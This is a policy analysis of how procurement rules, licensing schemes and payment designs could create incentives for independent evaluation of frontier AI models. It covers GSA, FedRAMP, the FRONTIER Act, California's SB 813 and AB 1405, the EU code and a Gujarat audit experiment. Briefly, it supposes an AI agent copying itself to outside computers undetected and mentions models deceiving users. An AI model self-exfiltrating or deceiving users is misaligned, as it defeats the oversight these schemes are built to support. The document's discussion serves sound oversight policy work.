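Large customers commonly ask software suppliers, and now AI suppliers, for certificates. The most familiar is SOC 2, a report in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls over security and sometimes privacy, confidentiality and reliability. ISO 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. A certified company has assigned responsibility for AI risks, has a process for assessing them, and regularly reviews that process.

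Both certificates involve an outside examiner and give a customer useful information about how the supplier runs its business, but neither sets a pass mark for a model. A developer could hold both and still sell a model that writes working attack code in response to a cleverly phrased request. AIUC-1, the insurance-backed standard for AI agents, comes closer to setting a pass mark, but it certifies only a particular product.

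If customers accept these certificates as proof of safety, a developer can earn R without anyone testing its model for serious flaws.

### A contract open only to evaluated models

A buyer can change this by making evaluation a condition of sale. If a government contract would bring the developer in the running example a profit of $10 million, and the developer has a 40% chance of winning it if allowed to bid, then being allowed to bid is worth $4 million. The table shows the developer's net gain from the thorough test and from the quick check.

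| Condition for bidding | Thorough test | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$3 million | $0.1 million |
| Any outside evaluation | $1 million | $4.1 million |
| The thorough test | $1 million | $0.1 million |

A buyer that accepts any evaluation gives the developer $4 million for doing what it would have done anyway. Only the strictest condition changes the developer's choice, raising the average harm averted from $20 million to $50 million. Even under that condition, the developer would keep the quick check and forgo the contract if bidding were worth less than $3.1 million.

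### What governments ask for now

In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies what to demand when they buy AI, and the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many agencies use. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) asks agencies to seek, where practicable, demonstrations and tests in conditions close to real use. The rules are stricter for "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions about matters such as people's rights, safety or access to public services. Agencies must test this AI before deployment and assess its impact, according to Federal Budget IQ. They must also stop or pause any use that doesn't meet the minimum requirements, according to National Law Review.

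When federal agencies test AI, they test a particular use, and they rely heavily on the vendor for information about the model itself. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) carries out President Trump's order that language models the government buys be truthful and politically neutral. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary such as a model card, user guides, and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask how the vendor tested for bias and what it found. OMB wants agencies to make the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment.

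Hickok (2026) criticises OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism matters more here, because a developer that already publishes system cards can satisfy most of OMB's requests without hiring anyone. The tests also cover a narrow subject, and the rules don't reward a developer for checking whether its model can help build a weapon. OMB does let agencies use the disclosures more broadly when comparing bids if they announce this in advance, so an agency could already give credit for stronger evidence of safety. The Pentagon issued its own guidance on the truthfulness and neutrality rules in October (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

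GSA went further with a contract clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. It lets the government run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and suspend use at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors have seven days to report a material change that weakens a model's safeguards or truthfulness. If the government ends a contract because the contractor broke its terms, the contractor may have to help pay for removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value.

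The right to test is valuable because it covers the system the government actually uses. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that a demonstration on a separate copy would not show a buyer how its own service behaves. Here the government is the third-party evaluator, and the developer cannot refuse the test and keep the contract. But agencies are not required to test, and one without skilled staff may never do so.

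GSA tries to solve this by sharing evaluation work across agencies. Its USAi platform lets agencies try out models before they buy. More than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, and 16 more were due to join by the end of the year (Bordoloi 2026). NIST, the US standards agency, has agreed that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation will help develop USAi's evaluation methods, which GSA says includes choosing and interpreting benchmarks. One good test can then serve dozens of agencies that would not have paid for it individually.

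British and European buyers also have more guidance than obligations. Britain's Cabinet Office offers sample questions for public buyers to ask bidders about their use of AI. The European Commission supports model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI. The clauses include a right to audit the supplier, but they are voluntary. The EU's AI Act provides for a "conformity assessment" before a high-risk system, such as one that decides who gets a loan or a benefit, goes on sale. The Act lets suppliers of most such systems do this assessment themselves, although Kahn describes it as external.

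None of these rules makes a thorough outside evaluation of a frontier developer a general condition of sale.

### How a requirement could work

Brundage and colleagues want governments to build audits into procurement, with especially strong requirements for areas such as health and defence. They also want governments to require frontier developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. If a contract included both requirements, each would create demand for evaluation.

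A buyer would have to decide what the evaluation covers. If it covers only the product on sale, it will miss risks from models that the developer uses internally. The buyer could use the AI Assurance Levels described earlier to specify how thorough the evaluation must be, for instance level 1 for an office chatbot and level 2 for a system that advises doctors. The buyer would also need a list of approved evaluators, because otherwise the developer could bring a certificate from the most lenient evaluator it could find.

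Model updates are the hardest part. Brundage and colleagues say that audit findings should state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Developers replace models often, and buyers get little time to react. On September 30, Anthropic told customers that it would retire one version of its Sonnet model on November 30, 61 days later. GSA's clause asks contractors to make reasonable efforts to offer a replacement alongside the old model for at least 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one.

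Thirty days is enough time for the hospital to rerun its old cases through a new model. Zava suggests that private buyers ask for the same right and compare the old and new models on failed tasks, speed and cost. Thirty days is far too short for a level 2 audit, which takes months. A workable rule would therefore require automated tests after every update and a full audit less often, for example once a year and after a serious incident. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar combination.

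The buyer also has to decide what happens to a model that fails. In the example, the thorough test has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, so permanent exclusion would cost the developer only $0.2 million on average. But a developer that already suspected a flaw would expect to lose much more, and might not apply. Letting it fix the flaw and retake the test would give it a reason to apply and to make the repair.

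### FedRAMP

The American government has run a scheme of this kind for cloud computing since 2011. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a company that wants to sell a cloud service to federal agencies generally has to show that it meets a set of security requirements. The middle of the three levels has more than 300 controls. An accredited assessor tests the service and writes a report, which government officials use to decide whether to approve it. Other agencies can then reuse the approval. The company has to keep scanning for weaknesses and have the service reassessed every year.

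FedRAMP shows that access to government customers can create a market for evaluation. Companies paid for assessments because they wanted the sales, and an industry of accredited assessors developed to serve them. The companies' gain from passing is almost entirely R.

The companies choose and pay their assessors, which gives the assessors a reason to be lenient. FedRAMP limits this by barring assessors from testing services they helped to prepare. Officials also read each assessor's report and can withdraw its recognition. In the earlier example, a paid evaluator gained from leniency until the chance of exposure reached 27%. If officials thoroughly rechecked one report in three and caught every lenient one they rechecked, that chance would be about 33%, and the evaluator would do better by being honest. Rechecking can also reveal leniency before an accident does.

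Rechecking every report creates a long queue, though. Approval under FedRAMP's traditional process often took a year or more and cost companies from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million. A company also typically needed a particular agency to sponsor it, so a newcomer with a secure product could still be unable to start. FedRAMP approved fewer than 300 services in its first decade.

In 2025, FedRAMP began a reform called 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks and lets companies apply without a sponsor. FedRAMP then gave priority to AI services such as chatbots. Faster approval lowers C and D. It could also lower q if the automated checks miss what a person would have noticed. AI evaluators have fewer reliable automated checks to choose from than cloud assessors do. For example, no check that a model won't deceive its users is as simple as confirming that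 a company encrypts its data.

An AI service with FedRAMP approval has passed a test of its cloud security, but that test provides little evidence about what the model itself might do.

### Small suppliers

Small companies pay nearly as much for an assessment as large ones do. A $1 million assessment takes 1% of a $100 million contract but 20% of a $5 million contract, which may be the whole profit.

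Many small suppliers sell products built on another company's model. Baker Botts, a law firm, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The first draft of GSA's clause would have required it to vouch for its AI provider, whose terms it had accepted through a click-through agreement it could not negotiate. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, asked GSA to phase in the rules and reduce potentially disproportionate burdens. Larger companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, complained about the second draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

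The final version of GSA's AI contract clause is milder than the draft. Contractors must use their best efforts to vet subcontractors and must report a material violation within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Zava notes that if an outside provider retires a model, the contractor only has to give notice within five business days and try to arrange access to the replacement.

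Requiring evaluation of the underlying model could spare small suppliers most of the cost. The developer would pay for one evaluation, and every company that built on the model could cite it and add only a cheap test of its own product. This would require the developer's cooperation, and OMB acknowledges that what an agency can learn through a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to help. A large developer would probably cooperate if hundreds of its customers needed the evaluation to keep their contracts.

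Small companies are at a disadvantage even without such a rule. GSA's OneGov programme, which negotiates government-wide discounts directly with technology companies, did not sign its first direct contract with a small business until October 2026 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*).

### Buyers who want the paperwork

Officials who buy AI usually want to start using it, so they may not ask how good a test was if the certificate lets them sign the contract and protects them from blame later. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could turn into "a checkbox exercise", and this seems likely wherever the buyer bears little of the risk.

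Government as a whole does have a reason to care, since it pays for much of the response to a disaster. That is an argument for a central body to set the standard and check a sample of reports, as FedRAMP does, instead of leaving each purchasing office to decide.

### Developers who can do without the sale

A purchase requirement has no effect on a developer that would rather lose the contract than comply. In early 2026, after a dispute in which Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract, the government told agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. But by October Anthropic was offering agencies a 40% discount with no minimum purchase under an expanded agreement (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). The company evidently still wanted federal customers,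 though a deep discount and no guaranteed sales make R smaller and less certain.

Even a small share of a large developer's sales can pay for a test. If a developer sells $20 billion a year and 1% of that is to the government, those government sales are worth $200 million, while the thorough test costs perhaps $2 million, excluding any cost of delay. But if testing holds back a new model for a week, it could put about $385 million of sales at risk across all customers, nearly twice what the government spends in a year.

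A government could avoid this by requiring the evaluation only before its own agencies use the model, and letting the developer release it to everyone else in the meantime. More developers would then agree to the evaluation, but if it found a serious flaw, the public would already have access to the model.

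## Licensed markets of independent verifiers

A purchase requirement affects only developers that want the sale. A government can go further by requiring every large developer to hire an evaluator and deciding which evaluators may do the work. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed such a system in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They thought governments lacked the technical knowledge and speed to write detailed rules for AI, but they did not want to leave companies to regulate themselves.

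Under their proposal, the government sets a target outcome, such as a maximum accident rate. It then licenses private regulators that can show how they would meet it. Developers have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which. The government checks the results and can suspend or withdraw a regulator's licence if the developers it oversees miss the target.

American legislators have mostly taken up a narrower version, in which independent verification organizations (IVOs) assess developers but do not make rules for them, as in Connecticut's pilot.

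Compulsory verification means the developer can't skip the test, and a good licensing system keeps q, the chance of finding a flaw, above some minimum. Neither raises s, the share of the harm that the developer bears, so the developer in the running example would still look for the cheapest test that satisfied the government.

Licensing also settles who counts as an evaluator. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord of September 29 does not define who is qualified or what independence requires. Two developers could both keep their promise of outside assessment with work of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and might gain from stricter entry rules, but the accord does lack these definitions.

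### What competition rewards

Suppose several licensed IVOs offer the thorough test from the running example, which finds half of serious flaws. One IVO invents a method that finds as many flaws with half the delay, which saves the developer $3 million. The IVO can raise its fee by almost that much and still win clients, so it has a reason to invest in better methods.

Now suppose another IVO offers only the quick check, which finds a fifth of serious flaws, and the government can't tell that this IVO is less strict. A developer that switches to it is $3.1 million better off, and the stricter IVOs lose business. Competition may therefore weaken qualities that a government can't measure, such as thoroughness, even as it improves measurable ones such as speed and price.

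Accidents are too rare to be a good measure. In the example, 5% of models still have a serious flaw after the thorough test and 8% after the quick check. Even if every remaining flaw came to light, a government that accepted a 5% risk of wrongly accusing a thorough IVO would need results from about 380 models to have an 80% chance of catching one that used the quick check. It will be a long time before any IVO has assessed that many frontier models.

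A government could learn more by planting flaws in some models and giving those models to each IVO to evaluate. If an IVO had to find at least eight of 20 planted flaws to pass, one using the quick check would pass only about 3% of the time, while a thorough one would fail about 13% of the time. The test would cover only flaws that someone knows how to plant, and an IVO that recognised the test could try harder than usual.

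### What an IVO has to lose

The main threat to a lenient IVO is the loss of its licence. In the earlier example, each client's future fees were worth $18 million to an evaluator, and an adverse report cut the chance of renewal by 0.3, for an expected cost of $5.4 million. If a lenient IVO is exposed and loses its licence, it loses the fees from all its clients.

The strength of this threat depends on how many clients an IVO has. If two IVOs share six developers equally, leniency is profitable until the chance of exposure reaches 10%. With three IVOs the threshold is 15%, and with six it is 30%. More choice also makes it easier for an unhappy developer to leave. If an adverse report cut the chance of renewal by 0.8, the threshold with three IVOs would be 40%.

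A single IVO would not have this problem, because its clients could not switch to another. But no rival would push it to improve its methods, and the government could not withdraw its licence without leaving developers unable to obey the law. Frontier AI has so few developers that any licensed market will be close to one of these two extremes.

The European Union has used licensed private verifiers for medical devices since the 1990s. National authorities approve these verifiers, called "notified bodies", and the manufacturer of a riskier device chooses and pays one to check the device or the company's quality controls. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality controls. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and the company's staff hid the evidence. French inspectors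 discovered the fraud in 2010.

The EU then called for unannounced visits and tightened its checks on notified bodies. Some lost or gave up their status, and the rest could not keep up with demand. In 2023, partly because of this shortage, the EU gave the makers of many existing devices until 2027 or 2028 to meet its newer rules. The episode suggests that a licensing authority has to inspect verifiers actively and may run short of them when it does, although one scandal does not show how often notified bodies make mistakes.

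### The designs side by side

The table compares a federal bill, two California laws and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| | FRONTIER Act | SB 813 | AB 1405 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Bill in the House | Signed, in effect from January 2027 | Signed, registration compulsory from January 2029 | In use since 2025, for developers that sign |
| Who sets the standard | Congress sets the outcome, IVOs propose methods, and the Commerce Department approves them | IVOs propose methods, and a state agency sets criteria for designating IVOs | State law, plus recognised industry standards | The code sets the process, and developers set their own risk limits |
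| Who chooses the verifier | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Whoever wants an assessment | The audited company | Developer |
| Who pays | Developer, under conflict-of-interest rules yet to be written | The assessed party may, if pay doesn't depend on results | The audited company may | Normally the developer |
| What the public sees | Summary and redacted report | IVOs' methods and funding, but not their results | Auditors' registration details, but not their reports | Summaries of the developer's own safety documents, where needed |
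| What a failure triggers | A compulsory reply, and possibly an emergency order if danger is imminent | Nothing automatic | Suggested repairs | The developer must reduce the risk before going ahead |
| Who checks the verifier | Commerce Department, which can revoke a licence | State agency, which can end a designation | State agency, which can remove an auditor from its registry | No licensing body |

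In all four, the evaluated company can choose its verifier. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims otherwise depend on the companies' own tests or on vendors they select.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's proposal. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with five original cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It had not become law by early December. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

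The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size. A "large" frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. It would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it follows the framework. A "very large" one, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough.

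Suppose an IVO finds that a very large developer's monitoring would not detect an AI agent copying itself to outside computers. The IVO sends its report to the developer and to a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, at the same time, so the developer can't withhold it. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or will do in response, and the IVO has another seven days to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction goes too far, the Under Secretary can review it.

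If the IVO concludes that the danger is imminent, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding of danger.

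Few of the adverse findings in the Belfer Center study drew a public response from the developer. Under this bill, a very large developer that failed to respond to its IVO would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But the bill lists no penalty for a developer that explains why it won't make a recommended repair. It leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

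The penalty is large compared with the cost of a test but small compared with a leading developer's sales. In the running example, the quick check is worth $3.1 million more to a developer than the thorough test, and four days of maximum penalties would exceed that. But a company that sells $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it might accept the penalty to protect an important release. Prosecutors could also ask a court to order it to comply.

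Under the bill, developers could release a model without waiting for an IVO's approval. This keeps D, the cost of delay, close to zero and probably makes the bill easier for developers to accept. It also means the public could be using a flawed model before the IVO reports on it. IVOs would report at least every six months, and sooner if new information overturned an earlier conclusion.

IVOs would have unusually strong reasons to report what they find. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed the bill's safety standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem, recommended an adequate repair, and could show that the developer had failed to make it. An IVO that stayed silent to please a client would therefore risk its business. The Under Secretary could also order another assessment to check an IVO's findings, much as officials recheck assessors'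 reports under FedRAMP.

This rule could make IVOs too cautious in their reports. An IVO could protect its licence by listing every weakness it could think of, which would make the serious ones harder to spot. The rule also loses force if the government is afraid to use it. For example, if there were only two IVOs, the government might hesitate to revoke one's licence because the other would then need twice the staff.

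Under the bill, a licensed IVO would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm unless the harm involved death or serious injury and the claimant proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity should attract firms that would otherwise refuse the work, but it also means that a careless IVO would risk little besides its licence.

The standard is also vague. A developer meets it if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings society $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. It could meet the standard, although few people would call a 1% chance of such a disaster acceptable. A model with the same risk but less than $10 billion in benefits would fail. IVOs would have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, and nobody has a reliable method for either.

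The scheme would not start soon. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the Under Secretary would have until June 30 to write the licensing rules. The duty to hire an IVO would begin up to a year after the first licence, so it might not apply until the middle of 2028 or later. Congress's auditors would report each year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were from the AI industry.

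### How SB 813 changed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on September 9, in a much weaker form than an earlier version that would have shielded certified developers from liability. Commentators writing before September are often describing that earlier version when they call SB 813 a failed bill.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records how legislators changed the California bill. An early version would have required the state's Attorney General to approve private bodies that would certify AI models and withdraw certification from models that fell short. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its developer would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care rather than full protection from liability.

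By January 2026, legislators had dropped the presumption and proposed a state commission on AI standards instead. The California Assembly later considered a version in which the commission would publish two sets of standards, one for obeying state law and a more demanding one for safety. The final version has no commission and gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency.

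Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until January 1, 2028, to decide how evaluators apply to become IVOs, what qualifies them and how they can lose their status. It must consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but its pay can't depend on the results.

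No developer has to hire an independent verifier. Sen. McNerney's office calls the scheme "voluntary" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, and the law expressly allows companies to develop and use AI in California without an audit.

In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that someone carried out an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This resembles the evidence-of-care rule in the earlier example, under which the developer still slightly preferred the quick check. The effect on incentives will depend heavily on how courts treat the audit's contents. If a jury hears only that an audit took place, a bad result helps the company as much as a good one, though the other side's lawyers will presumably ask for the report.

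### California's register of auditors

Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California will open a public registry of auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Evaluators that test models for other purposes will not need to register.

The independence rules cover several of the problems that critics raised about METR. An auditor can't examine its own work, and during an audit, the people doing it can't seek or discuss a job with the audited company. The METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic would have broken that rule if the November assessment had been a covered audit. An auditor also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had an important role at the company in the matter under audit.

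An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after finishing its audit. Under the final law, they can accept an offer as soon as their part in the audit ends. An auditor who hopes for such an offer has a reason to be agreeable, even if nobody mentions a job until the work is over.

Auditors must tell their clients, but not the public, what they could not examine and which evidence was missing. Anyone can report misconduct to the state, which can investigate an auditor and remove it from the registry. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead, and the state accountancy board handles complaints about them.

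The two laws help create qualified evaluators but do little to increase demand for them. Illinois did more in July, when its governor signed a law requiring major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

### What California's experts recommended

Later in September, Newsom named a group of experts to help carry out an executive order on AI (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). The recommendations developed under that order came out on November 18 and would make verification compulsory.

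According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), the state would set basic safety standards for all AI developers and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. The state could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

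Testing during training would close a gap in the FRONTIER Act's schedule, because evaluators could find a flaw before a model's release. It would also raise D if developers had to stop and wait. "All AI developers" covers far more companies than the handful that would need an IVO under the federal bill. Unless the state varied the requirements by company size, a small company could face a test that cost more than its product earned.

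None of this is law yet. Newsom has asked for action on AI safety bills within 30 days, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. California also lacks the evaluators to carry out such a plan right away. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. California's existing frontier AI law, SB 53, largely relies on developers to design and disclose their own safety practices.

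### Fifty states or one

The software industry objects to state schemes like these because a developer could face different rules in each state. Suppose a basic audit costs $600,000 and ten states each require one. The developer pays $600,000 if every state accepts the same report, but $6 million if each requires its own, and most of the extra money pays for repeated work. Scarce evaluators would also spend their time writing up the same facts ten times.

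SB 813 tries to limit the problem by directing the agency to match existing professional standards where practicable and to accept reports that companies prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act would deal with it by overriding state law. Trahan's office says the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets.

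The Illinois audit requirement would probably fall, as would much of what California's experts proposed. New York legislators would have less room for their own bills on third-party verifiers. SB 813 might survive because it puts no obligation on developers, and AB 1405 might survive because it regulates auditors. States could still set conditions for the AI they buy and regulate how companies use it.

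Newsom wants the federal government to treat California's framework as a floor that other rules can build on. A good argument for this is that nobody yet knows which design works, and differences between states would produce evidence. Developers would have to pay for some duplicated audits, but a large developer can easily afford them. The argument for a single federal rule is stronger if Congress creates a working system of IVOs, and weaker if the law displaces state audits in 2027 but the first federal IVO does not start work until 2028.

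### The European code

Developers of the most capable models can sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test these models for large-scale risks, in addition to running their own tests. The code does not license evaluators, but it requires them to have expertise in the risk and in testing models, keep information secure, and agree to protect commercial secrets.

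A developer can skip the outside test in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already proved acceptably safe. The second is when it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

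The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the incentive to end the shortage. If the thorough test would leave a developer $3 million worse off, it benefits if its search for an evaluator fails. The developer could offer a low fee, a short deadline or poor access and then report that nobody suitable had come forward. Whether this works depends largely on whether the European AI Office questions such reports. Since August, the office has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

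A licensing system could make the exception harder to abuse, because officials would have a list of evaluators the developer could have asked. The European think tank interface wants the AI Office to accredit assessors and oversee their competence and independence. It also wants the EU and its member states to use grants and competitions to increase the number of assessors.

### What the companies and Fathom want

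OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic and Microsoft have proposed similar ideas, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Besides verification, the bill offers OpenAI a single federal law in place of several states' rules.

In his November essay, Amodei called for a law that would require risk assessments and outside tests, place evaluators inside frontier companies, and let the government block risky training. He also suggested a pause of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build its next one.

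A pause of that length would be extremely expensive for a company that took it alone. If every frontier company had to pause, none would lose customers to a rival that didn't, which was the problem in the earlier example of two developers. The rule would have to cover foreign developers too, or the companies it bound would fall behind them. It would also give evaluators a fixed period to work before the model influenced its successor.

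Fathom has promoted a voluntary market in which developers seek verification because it helps them in court. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source, meaning the group that sponsored it. Fathom got a state framework for IVOs, but the enacted law gives developers much less legal help than the early version did. Connecticut's pilot also does no more than treat verification as evidence.

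These proposals change different terms in the developer's calculation. Fathom would lower what a verified developer expects to pay after an accident, which makes verification more attractive but reduces s. The FRONTIER Act would penalize refusing. Amodei's plan would add a government power to block training, which no developer could treat as a cost to be paid.

### Capture and the limits of verification

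David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term usually means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies can benefit from strict rules if smaller competitors can't afford to follow them.

Verification fees are unlikely to have that effect under the FRONTIER Act. A developer needs an IVO only if it spends at least $10 billion over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. A $2 million assessment is 0.06% of that yearly amount. Even for a company that only just counts as large, a $600,000 audit would be about 0.2% of its yearly AI spending. The objection is stronger against California's recommendations, which would apply to all AI developers, and against a power to block training if officials used it to favour established companies.

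The thresholds could also leave out dangerous models, because the Under Secretary could raise them but not lower them. If new techniques let a company train a dangerous model for $500 million, the company might escape both the audit and the IVO, and only Congress could change the law to cover it.

An industry can also capture a regulator by supplying the expertise it relies on. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know things that officials don't, but they have a reason to prefer standards their employers already meet. People also move quickly between advising on policy and working for AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write the Carnegie report on California's policy, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, now works at OpenAI. Their moves show how hard it would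 be to staff a licensing office with experts who have no ties to the companies, but not that either of them shaped the report to suit a future employer.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

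CDT's example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) found published audits from only 18 of 391 employers. The law covers a tool only if it plays a large enough part in the hiring decision, and employers judge that for themselves. Some of the other 373 may not have needed an audit, but outsiders could not tell which.

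The FRONTIER Act leaves less room for that, since it defines covered developers by computing power, revenue and spending. But its definition of catastrophic risk covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. An IVO would not have to check whether a chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves, or whether a model treats job applicants unfairly. CDT has noted that most industry proposals also focus on catastrophe and may miss harms to civil rights. SB 813 sets no such limit, so a California IVO could specialise in these harms if it found clients willing to pay for that work.

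Miranda Bogen, who leads CDT's work on AI governance and used to work on responsible AI at Meta, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". California's current laws have few such tools, since a developer can ignore an adverse audit and even keep it private. The FRONTIER Act would add public reports, deadlines and emergency orders. But if a flaw is serious and doesn't threaten an imminent catastrophe, a developer might still be able to publish the IVO's criticism, explain why it disagrees and carry on.

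## Payment rules that reward rigorous evaluators

A licence determines who may evaluate a developer, but how thoroughly an evaluator works depends partly on who pays it and for what. The best evidence comes from pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) compared the usual arrangement, in which companies pay their own auditors, with one designed to reward honest reports, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

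### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to get an outside audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though an auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the state could decertify auditors who filed false reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

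The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
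- In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but repeat readings showed that 59% broke it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come just from better auditors joining the scheme.

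Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in waste water. The dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over a limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed a plant's behaviour only when it expected the regulator to act on them.

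Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. Their measurements cover only two years, and they warn that auditors and the people checking them might eventually collude.

### What carries over to AI

The experiment can't show which of the new rules worked, because there were too few plants to test each rule separately and every plant in the treatment group got all of them. The bonuses for accuracy may have helped, since reported pollution in the treatment group had been falling but jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when they began. Higher income alone does not seem to have made auditors honest, since firms that earned the higher fee at some plants still misreported at others.

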